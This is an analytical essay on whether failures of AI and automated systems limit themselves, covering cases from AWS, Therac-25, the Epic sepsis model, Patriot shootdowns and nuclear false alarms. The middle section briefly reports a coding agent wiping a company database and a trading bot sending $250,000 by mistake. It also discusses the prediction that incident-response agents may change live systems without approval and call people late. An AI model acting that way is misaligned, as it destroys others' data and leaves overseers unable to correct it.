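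Circuit breakers halt trading in response to price moves, whatever the cause. South Korea's exchange halted trading in November 2026 after investors' selling, not a software fault, caused an 8% fall (*South Korea's KOSPI halts trade after 8% wipeout on AI losses*). Responding to price alone is useful in an emergency because the market can stop before anyone finds the fault, which Knight's staff spent most of an hour looking for.

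A price threshold can miss a ruinous error that doesn't move prices very far. A 10% threshold would probably have missed most of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake. Stopping that accident early would have required a limit on Knight's own orders or positions.

### The AWS outage, October 2025

Other kinds of infrastructure can fail in similar ways. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other businesses. Many of its services in Northern Virginia failed or worked badly for about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the engineering in detail but gives no figure for customers' losses.

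The fault began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Computers find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that supplies the numerical address for each name. Amazon used two programs to update DynamoDB's entry automatically. The Planner regularly produced new lists of addresses, and the Enactor entered the latest list in the directory. Amazon ran three independent copies of the Enactor so that the service could survive the failure of one.

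On the night of the outage, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it could install that list, a faster Enactor installed a much newer one. Relying on its outdated check, the slow Enactor then replaced the newer list with its own. The faster Enactor next ran its routine clean-up of very old lists, which deleted the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

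Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order. Perrow's theory fits this case well, because Amazon had added the extra Enactors to make the system more resilient, and the accident came from an interaction between two of them.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the directory after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but for many customers the worst disruption came later. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual computers, has a management system that must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical server, and it needs DynamoDB to do this. The leases ran out while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Engineers had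 no established procedure for this. They eventually cleared the queue by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management system's machines.

Three hours after the database recovered, EC2 could start new virtual computers again, but some had no working connection because of a backlog of network settings. An automatic health check tested these machines too early. Healthy machines failed the test, passed it a little later and failed again, so the system kept removing them from service and putting them back. To restore the lost capacity, engineers had to switch off an automatic safeguard that moved traffic away from apparently unhealthy machines.

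The original fault was active for less than a fifth of the outage. Repairing it did not end the remaining failures because they no longer depended on it. The cascade also interfered with reporting, as a faulty account system blocked customers from opening support cases for nearly three hours even though the support service had switched to another region.

Less tightly connected systems suffered less harm. Virtual computers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and said it would limit how much capacity a failed health check could remove.

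### The arithmetic of cascades

A simple model shows why some cascades die out and others do not. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total rises steeply as R approaches 1. It is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. An operator who connects a few more systems may therefore greatly increase the expected damage without noticing any change on an ordinary day.

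Cascades also vary widely in size around this average. If further failures occur independently at random (a Poisson distribution), then at R = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others, and a few long cascades bring the average up to 10. A record of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that the next one will end soon.

When R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. A cascade may still die out by chance, but otherwise only the size of the network or a stop from outside will limit it. The timing of the stop also matters more than it does for a steady loss. If R is 2, there will be 2,047 failures after ten rounds but only 511 after eight, so stopping two rounds earlier prevents three-quarters of the failures. If Knight lost money at an even rate, stopping after the same share of the time, 36 minutes out of 45, would have saved only about a fifth of the loss.

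In real systems, R is not constant. It can fall as the cascade runs out of components to damage, or rise as the surviving components take on the work of those that failed. Operators can also lower R. During the AWS outage, lease renewals that timed out led to more attempts, and the queue stopped shrinking. Engineers limited new work, which let the system again finish jobs faster than it created them.

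### The Morris worm, 1988

One of the first large accidents on the internet came from getting this arithmetic wrong. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) said he wanted to show how weak computer security was. He meant it to spread widely without attracting attention and to take up little of each computer's time.

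To prevent copies from piling up, the worm checked whether each computer already had one. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers always report that they did. He programmed it to install another copy every seventh time a computer reported having one, but he badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check.

Without that rule, R would have fallen to zero once every vulnerable computer had a copy. Because of the rule, a copy that checked for an existing copy m times would produce about m/7 more copies even then. Seven checks over a copy's lifetime would bring R to 1, and 70 would bring it to 10. Morris expected copies to disappear when people restarted their computers, but people typically did so only every week or two. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed under the load.

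A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, though this figure started as little more than a guess. The worm could run on only two types of computer, so the variety of computers on the network helped limit its spread. The court estimated that dealing with it cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

Morris and a friend at Harvard tried to stop the worm by sending out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it and prevent reinfection, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Morris had designed the worm to be hard to detect, but he had not intended it to block his own correction. A failure can hinder its own repair even when nothing in the system is trying to resist that repair.

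The worm was only partly a case of incompetence. Morris wrote it to break into computers without their owners' permission, and it did that well. His error was in the rule that controlled its copying, where one badly chosen number turned a nuisance into a widespread outage. The worm is therefore a poor example of a failing system that achieves little.

### AI in trading and operations in 2026

None of the programs in these accidents learned its behaviour from data. By 2026, people were letting AI agents spend money and run computer systems. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent somebody $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. The loss was much smaller than Knight's, but a single payment leaves no time for anyone to intervene. As with Knight's router, a limit on what the software could send would have helped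 more than a person watching it.

A larger worry is that many AI traders will make the same mistake at once. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) reports that Tobias Adrian, the departing head of financial research at the International Monetary Fund, warned in July 2026 that using AI in markets could lead to herd behaviour and flash crashes. The Flash Crash of 2010 gives this fear some support, since firms with separate systems withdrew at about the same time. Firms that relied on the same few models might react even more alike. But Adrian's warning is about what could happen, and the 2010 crash shows that conventional programs can produce the same result.

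AI is linked to recent computer outages, though often indirectly. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes several that occurred within a week in November. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, cutting off 450 million users. Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. A faulty router in Arkansas disrupted the Federal Aviation Administration's radar data and communications with aircraft, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before.

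AI models had found thousands of those flaws in the preceding months. Deutscher explains that faster discovery leaves administrators less time to prepare each patch, which raises the risk of human error. This plausibly explains some of the outages, but it does not show that an AI-discovered flaw led to any particular one. If Deutscher is right, AI contributed by being good at finding bugs, and the errors came from people who had to repair connected systems in a hurry.

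AI-written code is a more direct cause. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that such code has caused outages at four in five organisations. The figure shows that the problem is common, but not how long the outages lasted or how far they spread. AI agents can also do damage by acting on live systems. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

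Some engineers now want AI agents to handle outages as well. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should respond to alerts first and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. This could shorten many failures, since software can start work immediately at any hour. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects it to work in many cases but worries about the exceptions. An agent can repair a system without waiting for approval only if it has permission to change that system. In a complicated outage, it might make the problem worse, try again and call for help late or not at all. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since, perhaps while it was still making changes.

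Hochstein is making a prediction, and agents may turn out to be better than people at knowing when to stop. But at Knight, a repair spread the fault even though the staff had only eight servers to deal with and had installed the software themselves.

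## Medical errors that go unnoticed and are repeated

Knight's staff could see unwanted shares piling up in an account within minutes. Hospitals often get no such signal. Their patients are already ill, so staff can mistake a death caused by a machine for a death from disease. A doctor who sees one strange injury has little reason to blame equipment that has treated hundreds of other patients safely, and if the same equipment injures someone at another hospital, the staff there also see only one case.

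The claim that AI incompetence limits itself assumes that people notice failures. In medicine, noticing a failure means seeing that a patient has been harmed and then connecting the harm to the system. The second step can take much longer than the first.

People can repeat an unnoticed error even without software. In August 1996 staff at San Juan de Dios Hospital in Costa Rica replaced the radioactive source in a radiotherapy machine, miscalculated its dose rate, and treated patients for five weeks before anyone found the mistake. By then 115 people had received overdoses, and at least 13 of them died of radiation injuries. A miscalculation like this usually affects one hospital, but a manufacturer can put the same fault into every machine it sells, as Cruise did with its cars.

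### The Therac-25 overdoses, 1985 to 1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses. The state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had installed eleven machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

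The machine gave two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours it fired electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it used a beam with about 100 times the current. This beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam might reach a patient without the target and filter in the way.

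An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stopped the beam if the equipment was not set up safely. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. In a 1983 safety analysis, the company estimated a four-in-a-billion probability that the computer would select the wrong mode. It did not justify the figure and apparently excluded programming errors from the analysis.

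One such error injured two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back, corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the remaining fields. The software had already begun setting up the beam for X-rays, and it could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so that this took. A separate part of the program did register the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software had no check for the mismatch, so the machine fired the X-ray beam with the electron equipment in place. Only a fast typist could trigger the fault, and the centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before it happened there.

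The console showed "Malfunction 54", a code that the manuals did not explain, and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested, so it looked like an underdose. The machine classified the problem as minor and let her continue by pressing a single key, which she did. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

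The last of the six overdoses, at Yakima in Washington State, came from a different fault. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 the operator apparently gave the "set" command at that moment. The beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a lamp to line up the patient.

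### Twenty months to stop

The patients themselves noticed the failures at once. The first, in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Staff and engineers then explained most of the early injuries in other ways:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | The disease, or a normal reaction to treatment |
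| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
| March 1986 | Tyler | 16,500 to 25,000 | An electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | A software fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima | 8,000 to 10,000 | A second software fault |

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads. Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The second Yakima patient, who was already terminally ill, died of complications related to his overdose.

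AECL's assurances helped keep the cause hidden. After the Hamilton accident, the company modified the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the burn. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of AECL's safety figure. AECL also told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

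Experience with the Therac-25 also made its warnings easy to ignore. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all of them harmless. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Researchers use the term automation bias for the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The habit was reasonable given the evidence these operators had, since pressing the key to continue had always worked before.

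The Tyler centre put its machine back into service on 7 April 1986, after an engineering firm had ruled out an electrical fault. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine overdosed another patient. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and with her help the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, learned to reproduce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster. If the two accidents had happened at different hospitals, both might have remained unexplained.

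Even then the correction took more than a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, declared the machine defective in May 1986 and spent months asking AECL for better plans and tests, while hospitals kept using the machine under interim instructions. After the second Yakima overdose, an AECL manager said changes the company had designed but not yet installed would have prevented it. The FDA recommended an end to routine use in February 1987, 20 months after the first injury. AECL finally added hardware safeguards, including an independent monitor of the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

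The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began practising on it, then stopped for months. A physicist there traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the settings. The fault injured nobody, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The safeguards around the software explain why similar incompetence was only a nuisance in the Therac-20 but lethal in the Therac-25.

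Eleven machines must have given thousands of treatments, with six overdoses among them. Defenders of the self-limiting claim can cite that low total, but it does not show that people stopped the failure quickly, because the faults were rare and each machine treated one patient at a time. A small number of reports does not show that a device is safe either. American hospitals had no duty to report such injuries until 1990, and a government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Calculating a rate of harm from reports also requires knowing how many incidents go unreported and how often people use the device.

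Hardware safeguards did not become universal afterwards. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups engineers still used.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Therac-25 left burns, but when a program fails to warn doctors about a patient, the only sign may be that the patient gets worse. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, is hard to recognise early and often fatal. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official estimate that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis.

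In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a program that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The researchers discarded any score that came after a clinician had acted, since a warning at that point adds nothing.

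The Michigan researchers measured the program's "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). It also raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, there would be about 70 cases of sepsis and almost 200 alerts, of which about 23 would be correct.

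Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition but was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. A program that learns from such records can score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. A hospital that checked the program against the same kind of records would find that it agreed with the doctors, and cases that both had missed would not appear as errors.

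Later tests gave similar results on average but varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

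Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. False alarms remained common. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert setting could get very different results. The program also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and this excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

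The improvement has spread slowly. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. That was four years after the Michigan study, and those organisations would not have learned from a missed alert that they should switch.

These studies measured how well the program predicted sepsis, not how many patients died. Doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert, and no one has shown how many patients, if any, were harmed because doctors waited for one. The Epic case is therefore good evidence that a widely used medical program can perform badly for years, but much weaker evidence that it did great damage.

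### Why a smaller error can do more harm

A rough calculation shows why such an error can last. Suppose that 10% of patients with some disease normally die, and a faulty program raises this to 11%. No single death will look unusual, so the hospital can find the fault only by counting. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of d above a known normal death rate p, by the usual statistical standard, it needs about this many patients:

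n ≈ 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.10 and d = 0.01, the number of patients needed is about 7,000. A hospital that treats 500 such patients a year would take 14 years to reach that number. If 100 hospitals of that size combined their records, they would take about seven weeks.

The expected number of extra deaths by then is n × d, or about 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d. Because d is in the denominator, a smaller error causes more deaths before anyone detects it. A fault that raised the death rate to 15% would show up after about 280 patients and 14 extra deaths. The fault that raised it to 11% would cause about 70, because it causes a fifth as many extra deaths per patient but takes 25 times as many patients to detect. If the 100 hospitals each checked only their own records, the total would reach about 7,000 extra deaths.

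Real hospitals would often do worse than this, because they don't know the normal death rate exactly and may not be counting deaths at all. They could also do better, as Hager did with only two patients, by examining how the machine had behaved instead of waiting for a trend. But the calculation gives reason to doubt that milder incompetence is always safer. In the rough expression for harm, a lower rate of damage can lengthen the time to stop so much that total harm increases.

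### Fewer errors, but the same ones

AI can also make far fewer errors than clinicians. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which can ask for more information about a case, order tests and revise its opinion. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

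Those differences are large, but the cases were simulated and the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they might consult in a hospital. The study did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a trial with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Even if the advantage holds there, an average reveals little about which patients the errors affect. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 15% of a million patients and a program misdiagnoses 10%. Suppose also that 10,000 of those patients have an unusual form of a disease, which doctors miss half the time and the program always misses. The program makes 50,000 fewer errors overall but 5,000 more in that group.

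The program's errors would also be harder to discover. When some doctors recognise the unusual form, their correct diagnoses can alert the others. A second doctor who judged independently would catch half of the cases the first one missed, while a second run of the same program would catch none. Real doctors are less independent, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, and hospitals could use several different programs. Still, replacing many doctors with one program removes some of the disagreement that reveals mistakes. The program would be the better choice for most patients in the example, so the cases it misses are a reason to keep checking it rather than to reject it.

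A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening looked for this kind of hidden miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas and used a risk score to send each scan to one radiologist or two (Lund University, 2026).

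The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and epocrates (2026) reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

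This is much stronger evidence than a test on simulated cases, because real women received the screening and the researchers waited to see which cancers it had missed. The design could still have hidden a shared error, because if the AI system gave low scores to one kind of tumour, those scans would usually have gone to a single radiologist with nothing marked on them. But the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, so a serious blind spot for dangerous tumours is unlikely in that system and population. A hospital that later changed the software could not assume the same, and cancers that the new version missed might take up to two years to appear.

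## Weapons and nuclear warning systems

A hospital can look for a faulty program by counting patients over several years, but a missile battery's crew may have one minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen is an attack, and a president who receives a nuclear warning may have less than ten. The possible loss is also far larger. A weapon can hit the wrong target and otherwise work perfectly, and nuclear weapons put whole countries at risk. Because the first mistake might leave no survivors to learn from it, these systems provide the strongest objection to the claim that AI incompetence limits itself.

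### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people aboard. Patriot uses radar and a computer to detect aircraft and missiles, then fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

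Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but this changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles moved too fast for crews to engage manually.

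The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an automatic radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes:

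- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

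The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The software might have corrected its own error, but the crew acted on it first. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation found the crew had followed the rules.

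Commanders responded by adding a human check to prevent a second accident. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had reviewed the threat. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

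Better software would have helped, but it would have needed an extremely low error rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A system that correctly recognised 99.9% of those flights as friendly would still have mistaken 41 for threats, more than four times the number of missile engagements. Patriot's actual error rate per flight was much lower, but two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

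Exercises had already shown that Patriot was poor at identifying aircraft, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Crews reported near misses in the 1991 war, and Hawley warned of the dangers of automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. These warnings did not lead to sufficient correction, partly because the war had left the Army very confident in the system.

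After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that campaign. This supports the claim that people stop a failing system, though it took two accidents. The restriction was also risky. A ballistic missile can arrive before a distant commander has time to approve a shot, so the restriction largely removed the protection Patriot was meant to provide. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The restriction turned out to do no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

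### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The Patriot computer's mistakes killed people because a shot followed each one within about a minute. American nuclear warning systems made mistakes that looked far worse, but several steps separated a warning from a launch.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes those steps. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. If the data were ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers and took early steps to protect American forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. Officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North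 America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. In the same period they held four threat assessment conferences, one of them prompted by a real Soviet training launch.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Simulated attack data had entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system. The cause remains uncertain. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

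The response began before anyone had established whether the attack was real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Minuteman nuclear missile crews received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

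Officers found the error by comparing sources. Some satellites and radars sent their data straight to the other command posts as well as to NORAD. According to a declassified account in the National Security Archive that appears to describe this incident, officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and judged the threat false in under six minutes. A simulated attack is supposed to look real, so an officer with only NORAD's display would have had much less reason to doubt it.

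The errors of June 1980 were easier to recognise. NORAD continually tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent circuit began replacing some zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

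Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Engineers then changed the program to catch the fault if it returned. The fault returned on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The change did not immediately identify the fault, as the defence secretary told President Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

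One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates recounted in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date is more plausible because it fits the time of the call, and because the fault behind the June alarm turned zeros into 2s, which could explain the figure of 2,200.

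Official judgments of the danger differed. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June errors in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and "prevented any irrevocable reaction". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". These judgments are compatible, because an alert can alarm the other side without leading to a launch. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by putting their own forces on alert, one official would not rule it out.

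According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome depended partly on luck. If a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have been more willing to believe it. He also thought officials blamed cheap circuits and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

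### Petrov's decision, September 1983

The Soviet Union's best-known false warning came on 26 September 1983, during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. At a command centre near Moscow, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to say whether it was genuine. He decided in less than five minutes that it was false. The error was later attributed to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

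Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists several reasons Petrov later gave for judging the alarm false. He expected an American first strike to use a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. His distrust was unusually well informed, because he spent most of his time improving the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters. But he also called his decision "a funny feeling in my gut". Although he had good reasons to doubt the alarm, he had no proof that it was false, since the radars could not have seen missiles so early in their flight.

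Petrov stopped a false report from reaching his superiors with an experienced officer's endorsement. Writers often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but he did not control any missiles, and nobody can know whether his superiors would have believed the report and ordered a launch.

### Who or what limited the harm

The 1980 errors partly fit the self-limiting claim, because the randomly changing numbers looked wrong. The 1979 and 1983 errors fit it less well, because the 1979 display showed a convincing attack and the 1983 warning was at least believable. The harm in those two cases stayed small because people had other evidence, knew how the system could fail, and had a few minutes to think. Designers and commanders had provided most of those conditions. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, little outside information, and training that discouraged doubt.

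Four alarms that ended peacefully are weak evidence that people will always catch such errors. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of leading to a launch, all four would still have ended peacefully about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The real risk was probably much lower, since several people would have had to agree to a launch, but four peaceful outcomes alone don't show that. The sample is also biased, because if one of the alarms had caused a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it.

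Governments can also remove human steps. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch orders to missiles through a few officers in a bunker. With so few people involved, there would have been fewer chances for someone to question a false alarm, as Petrov did.

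### Scharre's analysis of autonomous weapons

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defined a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do between starting to fail and a person regaining control. It depends on how destructive the weapon is, what surrounds it, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to correct it. This closely matches the rough expression for harm, and Scharre likewise kept damage potential separate from the probability of failure.

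He compared four weapons for destroying enemy radars. All could use the same sensor and the same targeting software, so the same error could affect them all:

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Consequence of a targeting error |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar; it flies for about four and a half minutes | One wrong target at most, after which the operator can stop firing |
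| Harpy loitering weapon | It searches a wide area by itself for over two and a half hours | One wrong target for each Harpy, but operators may be unable to recall those already in the air |
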